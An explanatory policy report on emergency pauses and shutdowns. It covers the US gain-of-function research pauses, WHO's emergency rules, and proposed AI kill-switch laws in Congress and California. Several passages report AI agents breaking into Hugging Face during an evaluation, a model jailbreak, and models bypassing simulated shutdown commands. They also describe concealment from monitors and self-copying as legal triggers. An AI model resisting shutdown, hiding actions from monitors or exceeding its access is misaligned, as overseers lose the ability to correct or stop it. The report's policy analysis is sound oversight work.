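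But Khrushchev rejected the 1959 proposal and accepted a partial ban only after the moratorium had collapsed. By then, new tests had raised fallout levels worldwide, scientists were worried about radioactive iodine in milk, and the superpowers had come close to nuclear war over Cuba. The moratorium seems to have laid much of the groundwork for the treaty, while the dangers that followed its collapse made governments willing to sign. The moratorium was also worthwhile in itself, because it gave the world almost three years without fallout from new American, British or Soviet tests.

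## Pauses on dangerous virus research since 2014

The nuclear moratorium collapsed because nothing bound the parties to it, but a US pause on certain virus experiments lasted longer than expected. It began in October 2014 and was expected to end in 2015, but continued until December 2017. A second suspension began in 2025, and some of the research was still on hold in late November 2026.

Both pauses concern *gain-of-function research*, in which scientists alter a virus or other organism in a way that gives it new or stronger abilities. Some of these experiments make a virus more harmful or help it spread. Akst's *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research* describes the work that made the field notorious in 2012, when two groups gave the bird flu virus H5N1 the ability to pass between ferrets through the air. Flu researchers responded with a voluntary 60-day pause, which they extended to a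 year.

### The funding pause of 2014

The pause followed a series of accidents in the government's own laboratories. In June 2014 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that dozens of its staff might have been exposed to live anthrax because a laboratory had not properly killed the bacteria. The agency then disclosed that another of its laboratories had contaminated a sample of mild bird flu with H5N1 and shipped it out. *U.S. lifts funding ban on studies that enhance dangerous germs* (Steenhuysen, 2017) links the pause to these breaches. Neither accident came from a gain-of-function experiment, but they showed that mistakes happen even in secure laboratories, which is a reason to worry about such experiments. Nobody had said beforehand that accidents of this kind would stop the experiments.

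On 17 October 2014, the White House and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) stopped new federal funding for experiments that could be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible among mammals through the air. They also asked scientists who already had funding for such work to stop voluntarily. This left many of them unsure how to proceed, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Suspends Risky Disease Research*.

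The pause affected 21 projects. The head of a funding agency could exempt work that was urgently necessary to protect public health or national security, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, eventually let 10 of the 21 continue. In some of these, researchers were trying to produce mice that could catch MERS because they needed such mice to test drugs and vaccines. The exemptions made the pause more sensible, but they also suggest that its original description covered much work that officials did not want to stop.

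### Why it lasted three years

The government gave no end date for the pause. The Congressional Research Service explained at the time that it would last until the executive branch adopted a new policy on gain-of-function research. BioCentury's *U.S. calls pathogen research timeout* (2014) reported that the process should finish in 2015.

Most stages of the process could not start until the previous one was finished. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, first decided what a risk assessment should cover. Gryphon Scientific, a consulting firm, then produced an assessment of more than 1,000 pages, with a draft ready in December 2015. The board made its recommendations in May 2016, concluding that only a small subset of gain-of-function research was risky enough to need extra oversight.

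That conclusion could have justified releasing the other projects, but the pause continued for another 19 months. The White House published guidance for a new review system in January 2017, and HHS did not turn it into its own procedure until December. Each stage had a reasonable purpose, but the officials responsible for finishing the policy lost nothing by being late, and the scientists whose work was delayed had no way to finish it themselves.

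NIH lifted the pause on 19 December 2017, the day HHS published its framework for reviewing research on "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens". These are dangerous, highly transmissible organisms that have been made more dangerous or more transmissible. Under the framework, a panel would weigh the safety, benefits and ethics of each proposal for such research before HHS decided whether to fund it. NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) cites only the new framework as a reason for restarting. BioCentury's *Federal funding ban lifted for pathogen research* (2017) calls the framework a condition for lifting the ban.

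The government restarted funding because it had a procedure for judging experiments, not because anyone had found them safe. That is a defensible restart rule, since the risk varies so much between projects. However, the new procedure applied to very few of them. HHS has listed only three projects reviewed under the framework, two of which had been paused. Of the 21 paused projects, 10 had already been exempted, which leaves about nine others. Some of those may have ended or changed in the meantime, but the rest were apparently held up for a review they did not need.

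The reviews were also hard to check. HHS approved the two formerly paused projects, both on bird flu, without announcing the approvals or naming the reviewers. According to CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*, experts who welcomed the framework had already complained of gaps, including how to publish the results of such work responsibly.

### The suspension of 2025 and its missed deadline

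By 2025 the government had written a broader policy to replace the 2017 framework. It was due to take effect on 6 May, and universities had prepared for it. On 5 May, President Trump signed an executive order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), requiring officials to revise or replace that policy (Congressional Research Service, *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*). The order also suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", at least until the new policy was complete.

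This time the White House science office had a deadline to produce the policy: 120 days, ending on 2 September 2025. It missed the deadline by more than ten months. The magazine Reason (2025) reported on 18 September that the deadline had passed with no policy, and that NIH still seemed to be funding some risky virus research. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) is dated 20 July 2026, and officials released it eight days later. The order included no penalty or fallback if the policy was late, so the suspension continued.

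The new policy did not end the suspension either. It sorts the research into two groups:

- *Dangerous gain-of-function research* seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, such as making an organism spread more easily or resist treatment, and could cause serious harm to society. The federal government will no longer fund it at all.
- *Potential* dangerous gain-of-function research could lead to one of those outcomes. An agency may fund it after a new independent board has reviewed it to make sure that it does not belong in the first group.

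The pause has become a ban for projects in the first group. Projects in the second group stay suspended until the funding agencies have issued guidance and the board exists. The board was due within 90 days, by 18 October 2026, and guidance for universities within 120 days, by 17 November. The same policy gives agencies 180 days, until 16 January 2027, to issue their own guidance, but NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) gives them 120, so a scientist reading both documents could not tell which deadline applied.

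On 24 November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes for its researchers, still described the flagged projects as paused. It did not list any NIH guidance for the new policy and advised institutions to keep watching for it. By then, some projects had been on hold for well over a year.

### Researchers who could not tell what was covered

In June 2025, NIH gave grant holders less than two weeks to report any work that met the order's definition. They had to include unfunded collaborations and related research, according to the Washington Examiner's *NIH terminates risky ‘gain of function’ research ‘effective immediately’*. The University of Maine passed the demand on to its staff, along with a similar one the Department of Agriculture issued two days after NIH's, and warned them that other funders might soon issue similar demands.

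The definition was hard to apply because its list of outcomes is broad. One outcome is "altering the host range" of an organism, which scientists do whenever they adapt a human virus to grow in mice. Whether that counts as dangerous depends on the second part of the definition, the possible harm to society, which is largely a matter of judgement.

The 2026 policy is somewhat clearer. It defines an outcome as "potential" if experts would expect it with a non-trivial likelihood, which excludes outcomes that are possible but highly unlikely. But Baer (2026), in a law firm's analysis, *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research*, finds the line between prohibited and potential research unclear. The scope has also grown, from three named kinds of virus in the 2014 pause to all biological agents, according to UCLA's (2026) guidance to its researchers. RAND's *A Standardized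 Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) urges agencies to adopt objective, published criteria.

The penalties make this vagueness more serious. A scientist whose work may have crossed into the prohibited group must halt it immediately and report it within 24 hours. A researcher or university that fails to recognise such work can lose all federal life-science funding for up to five years. Careful scientists will therefore probably avoid many harmless experiments that resemble prohibited ones. Careless scientists may still not notice that their work is prohibited, which the policy partly addresses by letting the review board audit up to 25% of scientists' declarations that their work is not covered.

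An AI pause with a vague scope would have much the same effect. If a rule paused "dangerous training" under threat of heavy fines, the most cautious developers would stop the most work, while others would argue that they were exempt.

### The cases for and against the pauses

Supporters of the pauses argue that an engineered flu virus could escape and spread around the world, and that the public would bear a risk that a few laboratories had chosen to take. Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist, called the 2014 pause "really excellent news". NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, argued in 2025 that the research does not protect anyone from pandemics and might cause one through a leak. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, the virologist Simon Wain-Hobson, writing for Biosafety Now, a group that campaigns against such work, praises the 2026 policy for sending unclear cases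 to reviewers, because no list could cover every future discovery in biology.

Opponents think the restrictions cover far more than the few experiments that frighten people. The American Society for Microbiology objects that the broad categories in the 2026 policy will make it harder for the country to deal with infectious diseases. One of its officers told CIDRAP that the government should instead pay for safer facilities and better training (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). NTI, a nonprofit that works to prevent nuclear and biological catastrophes, saw promising steps in the 2025 order but also a threat to research that protects people from pandemics (*Executive Order on Safety and Security in Biological Research Holds Promise*).

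These claims are hard to test because nobody can count the leaks a pause prevented or the vaccines it delayed. The supporters have the better argument about a small number of experiments whose failure could kill millions, but the opponents do about everything else the wording covers, and the history of the 2014 pause supports them.

Both pauses restricted only federal money, so a company or foundation could still pay for the same experiment. In 2014 the government could only ask privately funded scientists to stop. According to the 2026 policy, stopping all such work in the United States would take a new law. Other countries can still fund it, although the policy encourages them to stop.

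### The World Health Organization's three-month rule

Under the International Health Regulations, a treaty that binds nearly every country, the Director-General of the World Health Organization (WHO) can declare a "public health emergency of international concern". The emergency must be an extraordinary event that endangers other countries through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated international response.

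Before declaring an emergency, the Director-General consults the country where the outbreak is happening. If they cannot agree within 48 hours, the matter goes to an Emergency Committee of outside experts, so the country has no veto. The Director-General must also consider the scientific evidence, the risk to health, the risk of spread, and the risk of disruption to travel and trade. The committee only advises, and in July 2022 the Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared an emergency over mpox although the committee had not reached a consensus.

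After a declaration, the Director-General issues *temporary recommendations*, such as advice on screening travellers. They expire after three months unless he extends them, which he can do for up to three months at a time. They may not continue past the second annual meeting of WHO's member states after the declaration. Amendments in force since September 2025 added a more serious category, the "pandemic emergency", and kept the three-month rule.

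Only the recommendations expire. The emergency continues until the Director-General consults the committee again and declares it over. The recommendations are not binding, so their expiry doesn't lift restrictions that governments have imposed on their own.

Tedros declared COVID-19 an emergency on 30 January 2020. The committee then met about every three months and advised at 12 meetings in a row that the emergency should continue. Tedros ended it on 5 May 2023. The outer limit on temporary recommendations should have applied from the member states' meeting of May 2021, but he went on issuing them for almost two more years. The polio emergency began in May 2014 and was still in force 11 years later.

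The time limit was of some use. The regular meetings made WHO publish its reasons and revise its advice every few months, which is more than the US government did for its virus-research pauses or for the June 2026 order against Anthropic. COVID-19 was also an emergency for most of that period, and a rule that ended the response in April 2020 would have been absurd. But the limit never ended the emergency declaration by itself. The person who had declared the emergency also decided on each renewal, with advice from a committee he had appointed, and the twelfth renewal needed no stronger case than the first.

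### Three defaults for ending a pause

| Default | Example | If nobody acts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lapse unless renewed | WHO's temporary recommendations | The measure ends | The danger may remain, or renewal may become routine |
| Continue until lifted | The June 2026 order against Anthropic | The measure stays | The authority never has to defend it |
| End once a named condition is met | The US research pauses of 2014 and 2025 | The measure stays | Whoever must meet the condition may have no reason to hurry |

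A pause with a named condition for ending it can be little better than an open-ended one. The US research pauses had a condition, but only the government could meet it, so they lasted as long as the government took to do so. But in OpenAI's September pause, the company that wanted to restart also judged whether it had met the terms. A condition works best when the paused party can meet it and somebody else decides whether it has. The same applies to conditions for relaxing an international AI agreement.

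Automatic expiry suits a measure if ending it early would do little damage, as with advice on airport screening. It is much riskier where one mistake could be irreversible. If the 2014 pause had expired automatically after a year, the bird flu experiments could have resumed without a new review, just because officials were slow.

A better arrangement would set separate deadlines for the authority and the developer. Suppose a government halts a kind of training and promises to set up a board to judge requests to restart. If the board doesn't exist by the promised date, an existing body named in the original order should take over the requests, so that the government's delay doesn't hold developers back. If the board exists and a developer has not met the conditions, the pause should continue for that developer. Any extension of the whole pause should require a published reason and the approval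 of someone other than the official who started it, and each extension should have to meet a stricter test than the last.

This would have exposed the delays in the virus-research cases sooner, though it would not remove the pressure to extend a pause or end it early. In May 2016, somebody would have had to explain why projects outside the small risky subset were still waiting, and in September 2025 the White House would have faced consequences for missing its own deadline.

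## The AI Kill Switch Act and its written triggers

The US virus-research pauses had a condition for ending but no dependable end date. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before Congress, has neither, although it lists in some detail what can start a shutdown. Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced it in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. The bill would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to slow down, restrict or switch off an AI system. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) presents the bill as a response to that break-in and to the June order against Anthropic, for which the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law".

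### Which systems and companies the bill covers

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) defines "covered technology" as a system for which the computing power used in development would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. A "covered entity" is a company that operates such a system, offers it to others through an online service and, together with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Personal, academic and non-commercial use is exempt. The Secretary would have to update both definitions within 90 days of the bill becoming law and every year after that.

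The revenue test may exempt new models, because a model launched in June has no revenue from the previous calendar year. If the test applies to each model separately, the bill would not cover a new model until the following January at the earliest, and Claude Fable 5 would have been exempt when Commerce restricted it. A court might read the wording to mean a company's whole line of models, and the Secretary could remove the exemption by rule. But people know least about how the newest models behave, so it would be better to settle the question in the bill.

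The bill also doesn't cover models that a company uses only internally, because it applies only to companies that offer the system to others. It probably doesn't cover developers that only publish a model's weights for download either.

### What companies would have to be able to do

Within 90 days, the Secretary would have to issue rules requiring each company to maintain the technical ability to:

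- stop a model's *inference*, the computation that produces its responses
- cut off users' access
- suspend an account, a user or a pattern of use that the company or the Secretary considers risky
- shut the system down

None of the listed measures halts a training run. The Secretary's orders may go beyond this list, so they could halt training, but a company would not have to prepare for such an order.

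The Secretary must also consider requiring milder measures that match the severity and urgency of the risk. A company might slow the model's responses, limit its computing power, disable one capability, or move services that depend on it to a backup system or an older version.

A company that learns of a serious incident would have 15 days to report it, which is longer than OpenAI's agents took to carry out their whole attack on Hugging Face. The Secretary could act sooner on information from other sources, but the company will usually be the first to know.

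### The four triggers

The Secretary could issue an emergency order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill defines four kinds, of which three are warning triggers and one is a harm trigger.

| Trigger | Type | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down | Warning | A dangerous system that nobody has yet tried to shut down |
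| Unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage | Harm | Everything before the damage, and possibly harm spread across many small incidents |
| The system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism | Warning | Any concealment that succeeds |
| A "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend | Warning | A system doing what a malicious operator wants |

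The bill gives four examples of a loss of control. An AI system might disobey instructions in a high-stakes setting such as critical infrastructure, change its own rules or safety restrictions, undermine a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, or gain unauthorised access to its own weights.

The warning triggers have no minimum severity. A coding agent that cheats on a software test instead of repairing the program is arguably pursuing an unintended goal, and an agent that leaves one command out of its log may have concealed an action. Under a literal reading, either case would allow the Secretary to issue an order. A separate requirement limits the Secretary to orders "proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident", but proportionality is a matter of judgement. Although the triggers are public, a company could learn little from them about when the government would act.

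The triggers are also too narrow in an important way, because they apply only "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The exemption is there for a good reason. Testers deliberately provoke bad behaviour, and developers would test less if they risked a shutdown each time testers succeeded. But testing also gives developers much of their early evidence of danger. Anadolu Agency points out that the Hugging Face break-in happened during an evaluation and might not have activated the law. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) adds that the break-in involved a model OpenAI had not released.

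A government lawyer could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that the agents had left that environment by the time they reached Hugging Face. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so OpenAI would have a decent defence. A better exemption would cover only what a model does inside the sealed test environment.

The June jailbreak probably would not have qualified either. On the public evidence, Fable 5 didn't resist a shutdown, hide anything from a monitor or cause enough damage to meet the harm trigger. The government might argue that the model had pursued an unintended goal, but by that reasoning nearly every jailbreak would count as a loss of control. The sponsors' claim that the bill addresses both incidents is therefore doubtful.

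A dangerous ability also cannot trigger an order by itself. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon would not meet any of the four definitions until it misbehaved or people died. For this reason, some proposals for developers to pause together use evaluation results as triggers.

### Orders, penalties and appeals

The Secretary would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which is part of the Department of Homeland Security. The bill requires the Secretary to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but it doesn't require their agreement. It also doesn't require any outside body to examine the evidence.

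A company that receives an order must carry it out as soon as practicable, warn users where it can, and confirm that it has complied. It must also preserve the model's weights and its *telemetry* (the records of what the system did). These records can help show whether the alarm was real and whether the system can safely return to service. The department must then verify compliance through an audit, an inspection or another forensic review. The Secretary must report each order and its basis to Congress, although the bill sets no deadline for the report.

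Ordinary violations could cost a company up to $2 million a day, and defying an emergency order up to $20 million a day. The larger fine comes to $7.3 billion over a year, so a company that earns more than that from a model could lose less by paying than by switching the model off. A lawsuit is probably the government's stronger option, because the Attorney General could ask a court to enforce the order.

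A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary, who issued the order, to reconsider it. The order stays in force meanwhile. The Secretary must decide within five days, and a request that gets no answer by then is treated as refused. The company can also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order, but the bill sets no deadline for the court.

### No rule for ending an order

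The bill sets no expiry date for an order, no renewal procedure and no conditions that would oblige the Secretary to lift it. A company could argue in court that an order that outlasts the danger is no longer proportionate, but it must go to court within 60 days of the order. The bill therefore offers no obvious way to challenge an order that was justified at first but became unnecessary in the fourth month.

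Another bipartisan House bill shows that this gap was avoidable. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office, a provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and expire after 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only on a fresh finding. Every order would have to state the conditions for lifting it, and the Secretary would have to lift it once the developer met them or the risk passed. The Secretary would have to justify the order at an expedited hearing.

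These rules are much better for the company and the public. They still let the same official renew repeatedly, and the summary includes no requirement that each renewal meet a stricter test. But the official must make a fresh finding every 90 days and so has to look at the evidence again, which the AI Kill Switch Act does not require.

### A hypothetical pause in numbers

The importance of an end date depends on how often alarms are false. In a hypothetical case, a widely used hosted model shows signs of hiding its actions. Pausing it would cost $2 billion in lost sales and disruption. If the danger is real, the model will cause $100 billion in damage unless somebody prevents it, and the pause would halve the chance of that loss.

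Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real. The pause saves, on average, ½ × *p* × $100 billion, or $50 billion × *p*. That is more than $2 billion when *p* is above 2/50, or 4%. In general, a pause is worthwhile when

*p* > C / (r × L)

where C is the cost of the pause, L is the size of the loss, and r is the share of the risk that the pause removes.

Now suppose that real danger is present in 1 week in 500. The alarm goes off in 90% of dangerous weeks, but also in 2% of safe ones. Over 5,000 weeks, the results would look like this:

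| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real danger | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| No danger | About 100 | About 4,890 | 4,990 |
| All weeks | About 109 | About 4,891 | 5,000 |

Only 9 of the 109 alarms are real, so an alarm means about an 8% chance of danger. Safe weeks are so much more common than dangerous ones that even a 2% error rate produces far more false alarms than real ones. The government would still be right to pause at each alarm, because 8% is about twice the 4% threshold, even though about 11 of every 12 pauses would turn out to have been unnecessary.

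This result depends heavily on how common real danger is. If danger occurred in fewer than about 1 in 1,080 weeks, the chance that an alarm signaled real danger would be below 4%, and pausing would do more harm than good. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how often it occurs. Much of the disagreement over kill switches is probably about this frequency, though people seldom say so.

The example also shows why duration matters. At about an 8% chance of danger, the pause saves $4.1 billion on average. If the first four weeks cost $2 billion and each further week costs another $500 million without making anyone safer, the pause stops being worthwhile after about eight weeks. It should end sooner if investigators find evidence that lowers the chance of danger below 4%. An order with no end date can therefore continue after it has stopped being worthwhile, without anyone deciding to extend it.

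A short first stage would reduce the cost of false alarms. Suppose a three-day halt costs $100 million and gives investigators time to rule out nine out of ten false alarms without dismissing any real ones. About 19 of the 109 alarms would lead to the full pause, and nearly half of those would be real. The total cost of responding to alarms would fall by more than three-quarters. This saving is the strongest practical argument for the graded measures in the AI Kill Switch Act, but it depends on officials using the first few days to investigate.

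In this example, the usefulness of a harm trigger would depend on how fast the damage occurred. If the $100 billion in damage built up over months, an order after the first $100 million could still prevent nearly all of it, but if it happened in an afternoon, the order would come too late. A good law therefore needs both harm triggers, which work well for slow losses, and warning triggers, which are necessary for sudden ones.

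### Leaving the switch with the company

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed a simpler bill, the AI Emergency Button Act. It would require developers to install a kill switch but let them decide whether to use it. On 16 September Kennedy asked the Senate to advance it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul feared that an open-ended requirement could affect search engines and medical software, and proposed a committee to study the risks first. Kennedy refused because he thought another study would only cause delay.

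Kennedy's approach makes political abuse harder, since no official can order a shutdown. But a company doesn't bear the full cost of a disaster. In the hypothetical case, a company that expected to pay only $10 billion of the $100 billion loss would raise its threshold for pausing from 4% to 40%, and would ignore an alarm that meant an 8% chance of danger. An official, by contrast, may order a pause too readily, because the official's department doesn't pay the $2 billion. An independent reviewer would help in both cases.

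Anthropic has proposed letting a court decide whether to block a model. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a private draft under which only Commerce could seek a block, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington. Commerce would have to point to a danger, foreseeable in the near term, of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Anthropic has an interest in making another order like June's harder to issue. But judges regularly grant emergency orders within a day or so, so requiring a court order need not cause a dangerous delay.

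On 19 November, three members of the House published an outline of the SAFE AI Act (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). It isn't a bill yet, so it has no legal wording to compare with the triggers and appeals in the other proposals.

Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can already request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict it, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The Commission may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider, and it can make the provider's promises binding. A provider that ignores a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission may act where this is "necessary and appropriate", a much looser standard than Lieu and Moran's list. The article sets no expiry date for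 a restriction and applies only to the European market.

### Objections and the sponsors' replies

Klaassen and Frazier say lawmakers have left several questions open. The AI Kill Switch Act clearly answers one of them, who would use the switch, and Lieu defends it as giving the government "clear authority and process". But the same official would investigate an incident, decide whether it qualifies under the Act and hear the first appeal. The FRONTIER Act is somewhat better because licensed outside organisations would assess the largest developers and refer any imminent danger to the government within 72 hours.

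It is less clear what the order would switch off. An order under this bill would go to a company that sells access to the model, which works if the harm comes from that company's own servers. If an agent has copied itself onto rented machines elsewhere, the ability to shut it down may lie with one of the other owners that Feldgoise and colleagues describe, such as a cloud provider or network operator, and the bill would usually give officials no authority over them. The sponsors emphasise the graded response, which helps an official choose how forcefully to act but doesn't give that official authority over any more companies.

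NDTV Profit reports further technical doubts. In controlled experiments, models have altered or bypassed simulated shutdown commands to finish their tasks. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, warns that a superintelligent system could manipulate its operators into keeping it on. Surya Ganguli of Stanford University recommends continuous monitoring and automatic tripwires rather than relying on one switch. These are good reasons not to depend on the bill alone, but they hardly count against requiring a working switch. They also suggest that the department should test the switches regularly, as stock exchanges test their trading halts.

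A shutdown could also harm people who rely on the model. The bill mainly addresses this through the option of a backup system or an older version. This is sensible, but the Secretary only has to consider requiring it, and an older version may have the same flaw as the model it replaces. The Secretary must consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when writing the rules, but the only test in the text for issuing an order is whether the order is proportionate to the incident, and the bill doesn't mention harm to users.

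Open-weight models are a bigger gap because nobody can recall the copies. In *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), Lieu stresses that "advanced closed-weight models" are already hacking other companies without authorisation. He is right that a law can be useful without covering every model, but his reply will become weaker if open-weight models become as capable. The bill might also encourage some developers to publish their weights, since that could take them outside the definition of a covered entity.

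In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited regulation, says he thinks it very unlikely that the government could use such a law quickly enough to stop a cyberattack, and "far more likely" that it would misuse it. The loose warning triggers support his concern about misuse, because an administration that disliked a company could probably find some occasion on which the company's model had pursued an unintended goal. The company could go to court, but its model might be offline while it waited for a ruling.

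The sponsors could fairly answer that the government already shut down two models in June without any written trigger. The bill would at least require a finding, a report to Congress and a route to a judge. But it does not make this procedure the only one, so Commerce could use export controls again. Under the FRONTIER Act, no other federal official could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That clause would do more to prevent a repeat of the June shutdowns than anything in Lieu and Moran's bill, although officials might still give a different reason for restricting a model.

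Thierer also expects companies to do the minimum that the law requires and stop competing on safety. Mark Beall, president of The AI Policy Network, which supports the bill, replies that "brakes are the reason cars go fast", because customers will prefer developers who can control their agents. But if customers cared that much, companies would build reliable switches without a law. The better argument for requiring them is that the public would bear most of the loss from a disaster.

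### The bill's prospects

By late November the bill, now numbered H.R. 9917, was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it in the *lame-duck session*, the weeks between the November election and the start of the new Congress in January. If Congress doesn't pass it by then, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

The bill's chances in the House should improve in January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both chambers. House Democrats have elected Lieu to their fourth-highest post, according to Broadband Breakfast. Moran has become a co-chair of a new cross-party group on AI safety. Trahan is revising the FRONTIER Act and may advance it without Obernolte.

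President Trump could veto any of these bills. In September he dismissed the industry's calls for a slowdown and called the idea that AI will destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes openings for bipartisan legislation but calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain under divided government. Any delay would give the sponsors time to add an expiry date and conditions for lifting an order, both of which the FRONTIER Act already has in workable form.

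## California's proposed emergency shutdown power

California may pass a shutdown law before Congress does. In November 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom released *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, an 85-page report that recommends letting state officials order a developer to halt a dangerous model. The state's Government Operations Agency wrote it after consulting the California Office of Emergency Services and four experts. The experts were Jason Goldman and professors Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich, according to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). The recommendations have no legal force unless the legislature enacts them.

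In 2024 Newsom vetoed the kill-switch bill, which would also have required the largest developers to accept outside audits. He thought it might hold back innovation. In 2025 he signed a milder law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. According to a California Assembly analysis, lawmakers removed an independent audit requirement from that bill to satisfy its opponents. The new plan would bring the audits back. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) attributes his change of mind to growing public alarm.

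### The stages of an order

The developer would have to contain the danger first. Each large developer would prepare a shutdown protocol with its cloud providers, covering how to stop training, disable agents and restrict access, according to Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*. Independent technical bodies would test the protocol regularly, partly to check that a model cannot resist a shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers. This goes further than the AI Kill Switch Act, which would not require companies to prepare to halt a training run.

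Saxena reports in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* that state officials could step in when the developer "cannot or will not" contain an imminent danger. The news site CalMatters describes a narrower power, for use when companies refuse to act. The broader version is better because a company that tries and fails to contain a danger can pose as much risk as one that refuses to try.

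Officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or of a serious risk that people will lose control of the model. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays a report by Anadolu Agency, the order would take effect at once and stay in force while a court reviewed it, though the developer could ask for a temporary injunction. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat. If cutting agents off from the internet were enough, for example, the state should not take the model away from every customer. Officials would withdraw the order once the imminent danger had passed, and the Office of Emergency Services would then investigate, identify lessons and update its safety guidance.

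Published accounts of the plan give a time for only two of these stages:

| Stage | Deadline | What the legislation still has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Developer contains the danger | None given | How long officials wait before deciding that the developer has failed |
| Developer reports the danger | 24 hours for an imminent catastrophic risk, 48 hours for other critical incidents | When the clock starts |
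| Officials weigh the evidence | None given | Who decides, and whether anyone outside the state must agree |
| Order takes effect | Immediately | The penalty for disobeying |
| Court reviews the order | None given | How soon the developer gets a hearing |
| State withdraws the order | When the imminent danger has passed | Who judges that it has passed |
| State investigates | None given | When the findings are due and who sees them |

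The withdrawal rule improves on the AI Kill Switch Act, which has none, but it is ambiguous about when the state must lift an order. A model that is switched off poses little immediate danger, so a developer could argue that the state must lift the order as soon as the model is off. The state could reply that the danger remains until the developer has repaired the flaw, which might take months. California's lawmakers could settle this by copying the FRONTIER Act's stated conditions for lifting an order and its expiry dates.

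Under SB 53, the state attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a company that breaks the law, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025). That maximum is far below the AI Kill Switch Act's $20 million a day, so lawmakers would need to set a much higher one for shutdown orders.

### A court that rules after the shutdown

Anthropic wrote to Newsom in October that courts should have the authority to block AI programs that pose severe risks, according to Politico reporting summarised in *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations* (Leathley, 2026). The company's draft federal bill would require the government to persuade a judge before a model goes offline, whereas California's plan would take the model offline first.

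If officials must wait for a judge before ordering a shutdown, the public bears the risk in the meantime, but if the judge rules afterwards, the developer and its customers lose the service until the ruling, even if the alarm was false. Acting first is easier to defend when harm could occur within hours.

Court review after a shutdown order takes effect is probably a weaker check than it looks. A judge who lifts an order that officials call necessary to prevent a catastrophe will take much of the blame if the catastrophe happens. Many judges would therefore leave the order in place until the evidence against it was very clear, which could take weeks. The law could instead let officials act alone for about three days, after which the order would lapse unless they had persuaded a judge to extend it. Officials could act as quickly as under California's plan, but the burden of proof would fall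 on the state rather than the developer.

### What "imminent" should mean

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk partly by its size, as one that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in theft or damage. The shutdown plan also requires the threat to be imminent, which could mean anything from minutes to months.

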